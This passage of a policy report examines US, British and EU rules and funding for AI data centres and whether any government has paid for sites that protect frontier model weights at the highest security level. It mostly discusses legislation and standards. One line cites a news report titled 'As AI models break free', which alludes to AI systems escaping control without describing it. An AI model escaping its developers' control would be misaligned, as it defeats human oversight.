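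A parallel dispute concerns the House's defence spending bill. That bill provides the money, while the defence authorisation bill, which contains Mills's provision, sets policy. House appropriators added language to scrutinise data centres before approving the spending bill by 34 votes to 27, according to E&E News' *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has argued that limits on technology from China, Russia and Iran would damage the supply chain when production is already expensive, and discourage companies from working with the military. The Association of Defense Communities relayed his argument from another outlet's report in *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims* (2026).

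The House passed the authorisation bill on 22 July 2026 with Mills's provision in it. Picon (2026) reported in *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* that the bill faced trouble in the Senate, where Democrats were protesting against the war with Iran. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House's bill with a text that had come only from the Senate's armed services committee, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The newest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. It seems to be a compromise between the two chambers, because it comes with a joint explanatory statement.

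Provisions that only one chamber has passed often drop out of such compromises or gain exceptions. The July vote is the last confirmed step for Mills's provision, which will bind leaseholders only if both chambers pass a text that contains it and the president signs it. Carlyle and CyrusOne would be wise to trace the origin of their components anyway, since they could order equipment under one set of rules and install it under another.

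### Critical infrastructure and the rules already in force

Another proposal is to designate data centres as critical infrastructure, which the United States has partly done. New America, a US think tank, notes that NSM-22, a Biden memorandum of April 2024, treats data centres as part of critical infrastructure, but that there are no cybersecurity requirements specific to AI data centres. The memorandum kept the existing list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which does not include data centres. In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of the policy.

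A separate designation would give AI data centres a lead agency, a regular channel for threat warnings and a stronger claim on government help in an emergency. These are useful and inexpensive. But the designation would not set a standard, and it would also cover thousands of ordinary data centres. An agency responsible for all of them would worry most about outages, which affect the most people, and less about the secret theft of one company's weights. A narrower designation for sites that hold frontier models would fit the problem better.

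Several rules already bind private data centres, whether or not the developer takes public money. WilmerHale lists export controls on chips, the Justice Department's programme to keep sensitive data from countries of concern, and the federal review of foreign investment, which can also cover purchases of land near certain military installations. These rules govern who may use a site's chips, see its data or own it, but they do not require a physically strong building.

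US agencies have had trouble meeting even ordinary requirements for their own data centres. A 2023 law told the White House budget office to set minimum requirements for federal data centres. *Federal Data Centers*, a November 2026 audit by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, found that only 4 of the 21 agencies with data centres had fully addressed the requirement on information and physical security, while the other 17 had partly addressed it. The audit relied on the agencies' documents, so some sites may be more secure than the documents show. The law expired on 1 October 2026, and the GAO has asked Congress to renew or replace it. Enforcing SL5 would require inspectors with far more time and expertise than this system has had.

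### Britain and the European Union

The British government gave the University of Bristol £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 NVIDIA accelerators that opened fully in July 2025. The American programmes mostly offer land rather than money for machines.

Bristol uses the Cyber Assessment Framework for Isambard-AI. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote the framework for organisations that run essential services. It describes results, such as controlling who can reach a system or noticing an intrusion, and an assessor judges how fully the organisation has achieved each one. A separate profile lists the results that a particular kind of organisation has to achieve, so knowing that a site uses the framework is not enough to know what standard it must meet.

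The framework is a sensible choice for a research machine, and its focus on results discourages box-ticking. It does not require shielded racks, a weight enclave or a hardware limit on outgoing data. Isambard-AI could hardly have these and still serve researchers who connect remotely from many institutions. Much of what they study is public, so a foreign intelligence service would gain less by breaking in. This assessment would change if a developer or a government body kept the weights of an unreleased frontier model there.

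Britain has gone further than the United States by designating data centres as critical national infrastructure, which it did in September 2024. The designation brought them closer government support in emergencies but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, was meant to add those duties. As introduced, it covered data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. A frontier AI developer's own training site would be far above the second threshold. Such duties require measures in proportion to the risk, and a regulator would have to decide whether the risk includes a state attack with a billion-dollar budget.

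In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each that would combine public and private investment. It later spoke of up to five such sites, and by June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest. The EU also supports a network of smaller AI factories around its public supercomputers.

The main security duties for European data centres come from general law. The NIS2 Directive obliges data centre providers to manage risks to their systems and physical surroundings, and regulators can fine the most important providers up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike NIST's draft, the directive is binding, but it requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures without specifying a class of attacker. Its definition of a data centre service also excludes in-house data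 centres, so a company that trains models in its own data centre might escape the rules for providers, though it could be subject to NIS2 for other reasons.

EU funding rules also allow the EU to exclude foreign-controlled companies from some projects on security grounds. Used well, this power could keep untrusted suppliers out of a gigafactory, but it would not make the finished building harder to break into.

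National governments in Europe also invest alongside foreign partners. New America mentions a planned French campus, billed as Europe's largest, involving the state investment bank Bpifrance, the AI company Mistral, NVIDIA and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. Under Biden's order, a leaseholder would have had to report an investor like MGX, and officials could have limited its role. France has its own review of foreign investment, but a public investor could go further and make its money conditional on a security standard. A government has few better opportunities to do this than when it buys a share before the design is final.

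### Whether anyone has paid for SL5

None of these programmes has funded an SL5 site, and no government appears to have announced one. This is not very surprising, because the first draft of an SL5 standard dates from March 2026, accelerators that meet it do not exist yet, and no official body accredits sites against it. The nearest public commitment is the Action Plan's sentence about the most capable state attackers, which has so far led to a voluntary draft on computing equipment.

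Secret programmes make this answer less certain. Governments have run AI models on classified networks for some time. In 2024 Microsoft set up a version of GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network with no internet connection, where the model could read files but not learn from them. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on computing for US government customers, including cloud regions for secret and top-secret work. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. Such sites already have several features of an SL5 site, including isolated networks, accredited rooms and security-cleared staff.

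Classified clouds were built to protect government data, and they hold model weights because agencies want to use the models. If the developer also keeps the same weights in its commercial data centres, as with GPT-4, a thief can target those copies instead. An equivalent of SL5 for the weights would have to cover every copy, from the first training checkpoint onwards.

A small project would be easier to keep secret than a large one. The US government publishes the total of its national intelligence budget, which was $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, but almost no details. An $880 million inference pilot would be little more than 1 per cent of that, so one could already exist without the public knowing. A gigawatt SL5 site at $49 billion would take nearly two thirds of a year's budget, and anyone could see its land, power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images.

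Security inside a visible site is much easier to conceal. A company could build an ordinary-looking campus and fit out one hall to a classified standard, and neither permits nor photographs would reveal it. Cooperation between government and developers is also partly secret. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. A hidden pilot or hall is therefore possible, but a secret government-funded programme to build full-scale SL5 training sites is very unlikely.
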